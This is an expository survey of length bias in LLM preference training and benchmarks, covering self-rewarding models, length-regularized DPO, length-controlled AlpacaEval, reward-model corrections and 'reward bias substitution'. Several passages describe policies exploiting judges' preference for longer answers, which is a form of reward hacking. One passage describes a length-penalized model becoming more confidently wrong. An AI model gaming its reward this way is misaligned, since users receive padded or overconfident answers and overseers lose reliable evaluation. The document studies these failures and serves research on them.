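Answer length grows most when training repeats the cycle of answering and labeling, with a model supplying the labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70B Llama 2 model write four answers to each new prompt and score them out of five, then used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Its average answer length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 before the first round of DPO to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second (presumably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit).

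Answers grew longer even though the model's agreement with human rankings improved over the same period, from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. The researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed to the model's rising win rates. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, they also found larger gains over the baseline in later rounds.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds of preference training on a 7B model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. By the third round, the model's answers averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. Its win rate over GPT-4 was 57.6%, but adjusting for length lowered this to 45.5%. Its MT-Bench score was 6.41 out of 10, down from 6.59 before the training. Together, these results suggest that the model was winning comparisons through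 length.

They then added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right] + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ was 0.02. If the winner is 50 tokens longer, the new term already supplies a margin of one point, so the pair has less effect on the policy, but a pair with a shorter winner has more. When the second and third rounds used this term, answers averaged 2,045 characters. The plain win rate fell to 50.3%, while the length-adjusted win rate rose to 50.5% and the MT-Bench score rose to 7.02.

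Repeated rounds of training can produce this growth whether the labels come from people or an AI. Chen and colleagues point out that long answers that win in one round become more likely in the next. Their method and the length-regularized one also use the latest model as the new reference in each round, so the KL penalty no longer measures distance from the original model. In the worked example, three rounds at $\lambda = 0.5$ with the same reward would lengthen answers by 150 tokens instead of 50, as if $\lambda$ had been a third as large. Neither the self-rewarding experiment nor the length-regularized one included a matching run with human labels, so neither shows how much of the growth came from using an AI judge.

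Geng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels by training models on the same pairs of answers, labeled in two ways. The first set of labels always ranked a 3B model's answer above a 1.5B model's. GPT-4o produced the second set and chose the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the first set, which the researchers attribute to LLM judges' known preference for length.

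But the comparison is with a rule rather than people, and the rule tended to prefer shorter answers. Its preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. Training on labels from a judge with no preference for length could therefore also have produced longer answers than training on the rule's labels did.

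Lee and colleagues compared a model trained on human labels with one trained on PaLM 2's labels for the same pairs of summaries, with nearly identical later training. The two models' summaries differed in average length by only three characters. Human evaluators who compared the models directly split evenly, and adjusting for length lowered the win rate of the model trained on AI labels only from 50% to 47%. In helpful dialogue, the adjustment lowered it from 52% to 50%. It also lowered both dialogue models' win rates over the starting model to 61%, from 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. On summaries, both models' win rates over the starting model fell by 12 points.

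The researchers initialized the two reward models for summaries differently, so the two arms weren't perfectly matched. The summaries also had a 128-token cap, but that probably isn't why their lengths were so similar, since an average of 164 characters is only about 40 tokens. The task is a bigger limitation, because a summary of a Reddit post is supposed to be short and has much less room to grow than a chat answer.

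Saito and colleagues' bias scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggest that training on AI labels would lengthen chat answers more than training on human labels. *AlpacaFarm* trained chat models on both kinds of label and found that answers got longer with either. But it used a KL coefficient ten times larger with human labels, so its runs differed in more than the labels.

The two preference rates in *AlpacaFarm* give a rough idea of how large the difference might be. The AI judges preferred the longer answer 64% of the time and people did 62% of the time, which makes the AI preference about 18% stronger in log-odds, the scale on which rewards add up. In the worked example, a policy whose answers grew by 50 tokens under human labels would add about 59 under AI labels, so most of the growth would come from the preference that people and AI judges share. The gap could be wider with other judges,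 because *AlpacaFarm* built its pool of judges to imitate people.

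## Corrections for length and where they fail

Developers can correct for length in the benchmark score, the preference labels, the training loss or the reward. Correcting the score changes only how finished models rank. The other three change how a model writes, and their side effects are harder to see.

### The benchmark score

On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's, and prompting a model for shorter or longer answers can greatly change its uncorrected win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, which also supplied the baseline answers. Its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% when they told it to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

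Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(a_m - a_b + c_m \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + (d_m - d_b)\,h_x\Big)$$

The difference $a_m - a_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $c_m$ is the weight of length in the verdicts on this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off, extra words count for less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The last term accounts for how hard the prompt is for the baseline, which $h_x$ measures.

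Setting $\Delta_x$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the corrected win rate. Suppose a model has a general advantage of −0.5 and its long answers add 0.7. Ignoring the last term, its uncorrected win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, and its corrected one is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%. The corrected rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's, without generating answers of that length. AdapAlpaca instead compares real answers of similar length. Neither method can separate padding from useful detail.

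The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, and the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. Agreement with Arena is also an imperfect test, because Arena's voters may themselves prefer longer answers.

The corrected score is less sensitive to instructions about length, but how much less depends on the model. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's highest and lowest scores under different length instructions shrank from 41 points to 10, and the gap for Mixtral, an open model, shrank from 11 points to less than 1. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some change in the score is legitimate, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

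In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers from Meta and New York University fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to obey word limits and then varied the limits. The corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and at the best length the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium. A developer can therefore still gain several points by tuning length alone.

The researchers argue that many prompts have no right length until someone states one. They added a word limit to each prompt and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. The limit was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49% of the time. This method removes the advantage of writing more, but it doesn't measure how well a model chooses a length for itself.

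Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against gaming in the other direction. A developer could cut off a model's answers to the prompts on which it does badly. The model's losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the corrected score. A mild penalty on the size of $c_m$ makes the regression attribute such losses to the model first.

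### The labels

The Allen Institute for AI filtered the preference data for Olmo 3, the open model family it released in 2025, by length. In a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs built without a judge, it was at least 564 tokens longer. The judge therefore can't be the only source of much longer preferred answers, and replacing it with an unbiased one would not have removed them.

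Such a filter also discards pairs in which the longer answer was better, which can badly weaken the reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, balancing the WebGPT data removed most of what the model had learned.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds training pairs instead of discarding them. When the longer answer won, the researchers made a copy of the pair with a word limit in the instruction, set between the two lengths. The longer answer breaks this limit, so they reversed the label on the copy. They also made copies with limits that both answers met, and kept the original label on those. A Llama 2 70B model trained with DPO on the enlarged data broke 7.1% of the limits, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO.

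But the method helps little when the user sets no length limit. On ordinary AlpacaEval prompts, the same model averaged 220 words, compared with 211 for the model trained with plain DPO. A Llama 3 8B model's average instead fell from 188 words to 158.

### The training loss

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) changes the DPO loss rather than the labels. Its method, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for each token in the response. Solving for the original reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives $r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \lambda\log Z(x)$. The resulting loss is $-\,\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(u + b)]$, where $u$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss and $b = \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$. This is the same loss as in the length-regularized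 iterative training described earlier.

Each pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down in proportion to a weight, $\sigma(-u-b)$. At the start of training $u$ is zero, so in ordinary DPO every pair has a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.38, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.62. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

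The Meta and New York University researchers report that they had to reverse the sign of the length term in the equation Park and colleagues published. With the wrong sign, long preferred responses would influence training more than they do in plain DPO.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared R-DPO with BA-DPO, a method that learns the size of the adjustment from the labels. They call an answer long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. In the simplest version of BA-DPO, the adjustment $b$ is a learned number when the winner is long, minus that number when the loser is long, and zero otherwise. They trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators.

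| | Qwen 0.5B: tokens | Qwen 0.5B: gap | Llama 8B: tokens | Llama 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one shared parameter | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the length that DPO had added to the smaller model's answers and 89% of the length it had added to the larger model's. BA-DPO removed about half. SamPO, another correction for length, produced answers of 421 tokens from the smaller model, which was longer than with plain DPO.

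The "gap" is how often the policy's implied reward agrees with the annotators on held-out pairs when one answer is long, minus how often it agrees when neither is. Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that the bias has reversed and the policy now prefers the shorter answer.

That conclusion is too strong, because a reward with no length preference can also have a negative gap. In an invented example, the better answer in every pair has an advantage of 1 in log-odds, annotators add 1 for a long answer, and long answers are better half the time. A reward that always identifies the better answer agrees with the annotators on 73% of the pairs of similar length. On pairs that differ in length, it agrees 88% of the time when the long answer is better and 50% when the short one is, which averages 69%. The gap is −0.04, the same as R-DPO's. R-DPO's answers were also still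 slightly longer than the starting model's, which doesn't look like a reversal.

By the same reasoning, BA-DPO's near-zero gap is less reassuring, because it may reflect a remaining preference for length. The study's judge was a reward model whose scores rose with length, so those scores can't be used to determine which policy was better.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the labels can't determine how much to correct. If a constant is added to the true reward of every long answer and subtracted from every annotator's bias, the probability of every label stays the same. The data are therefore equally consistent with length being valuable and with everyone overrating it. BA-DPO's default solution is to stay close to the starting model's behavior, a choice that Ferrara and colleagues describe as normative. R-DPO has a similar problem, because somebody has to choose $\alpha$.

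A badly chosen strength can do damage. At the published strength of 0.02, R-DPO cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. It also raised the share of answers containing markdown to 70%, even after adjusting for length, from 58% in the starting model and 62% after DPO. The iterative training described earlier used 0.02 without such a collapse in length, so a value that works in one setup may not work in another.

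### The reward

A developer who uses a separate reward can correct it before or during reinforcement learning. Nvidia's developers trained Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) with group-relative length control, which adjusts an answer's reward according to its length relative to other answers to the same prompt. They report that this cut verbosity by 30%. They also say that most of the growth in length had been in reasoning traces, which the judge did not see, and that the growth was therefore not reward hacking. A judge can't directly reward the length of text it never reads, so the result is better evidence that length control shortens reasoning than that it corrects verbosity bias.

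Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They collected the final-layer activations for concise and verbose correct answers to the same math questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ associated with verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activation $h$ of every new answer before the model computed its score:

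$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

In the test, each reward model scored a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Concise correct answers averaged 171 words, incorrect ones 184 and verbose correct ones 477. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
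|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

All four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues think the models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A reader may reasonably prefer concise answers, but hardly enough to choose a wrong answer over a wordy correct one. The older model was 83.7% accurate when the correct answer was verbose but performed at chance when it was concise, so the higher score came from rewarding length.

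These results don't show that the newer models penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length (correlation 0.27). The verbose math answers were also rewrites that a model produced on request, and ordinary long answers may be better than these.

Removing the direction restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models, and the small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the older model.

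*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler correction, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same five reward models. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is a poor measure of how well the correction works for either. For two of the five reward models, answers selected using the corrected scores lost to those selected using the original scores more often than they beat them.

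### When another bias takes over

Even a correction that shortens answers as intended can make them worse in another respect. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias leads the model to exploit another, correlated feature during training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to each prompt and favors those above the group's average. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

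| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the strongest length penalty, the model was wrong more often on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it answers in its own words. It also gave a slightly higher probability of being right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not fall, which is evidence against general damage. Training without the penalty left accuracy and stated confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline.

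Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score lower anyway. Fein and colleagues found strong evidence of that tendency. When they began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five reward models scored it above an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

The experiment gives better evidence of the harm than of the mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence, and they did not measure refusals. The strongest penalty also made answers shorter than the starting model's, so it did more than cancel the increase in length from training. Under that penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The experiment used one 3B policy, one reward model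 and one set of training prompts, and a larger model might lose less.

A test on a fixed set of answers would have missed the decline. Such a test can show that a corrected reward no longer favors length among those answers, but training produces new ones, and what they lose along with length depends on the model that writes them. The covariance formula from the previous section makes this precise. If the features of an answer are normally distributed and the reward is linear in them, subtracting $c$ points per token changes the average of another feature $f$ by

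$$-\frac{c\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{length},\, f)}{\lambda}$$

The length penalty lowers accuracy if the starting model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, and raises it if they tend to be less accurate. The fixed answers usually come from other models, so they contain no information about how length and accuracy are related in the starting model's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models and keeping the reward, the correction and the test answers the same. The correction succeeds cleanly with the first model, succeeds with the second but has a side effect on another feature, causes a harmful substitution with the third, and only lowers quality with the fourth. Every test on the fixed answers gives identical results in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer.

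If the test answers come from the starting model, however, a tester who knows $\lambda$ can reweight them to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable if the trained model writes answers that the starting model rarely would.

The formula also implies that a length penalty will raise confidence whenever the starting model's shorter answers are more confident, even if the reward doesn't favor confidence. The rise in the GRPO experiment could therefore be partly a side effect of the penalty rather than a result of training "exploiting" a reward for confidence. If so, correcting the reward for confidence as well as length might not undo the rise.

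Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by running best-of-N sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then comparing the new answers for quality and at least for length, confidence and sycophancy. They advise repeating the test with two or more starting models from different families. They also advise reporting how the correction changes the spread of the reward scores, since shrinking the scores has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting preference training reported enough to rule out substitution, and their own protocol can rule it out only for the features a developer measures.
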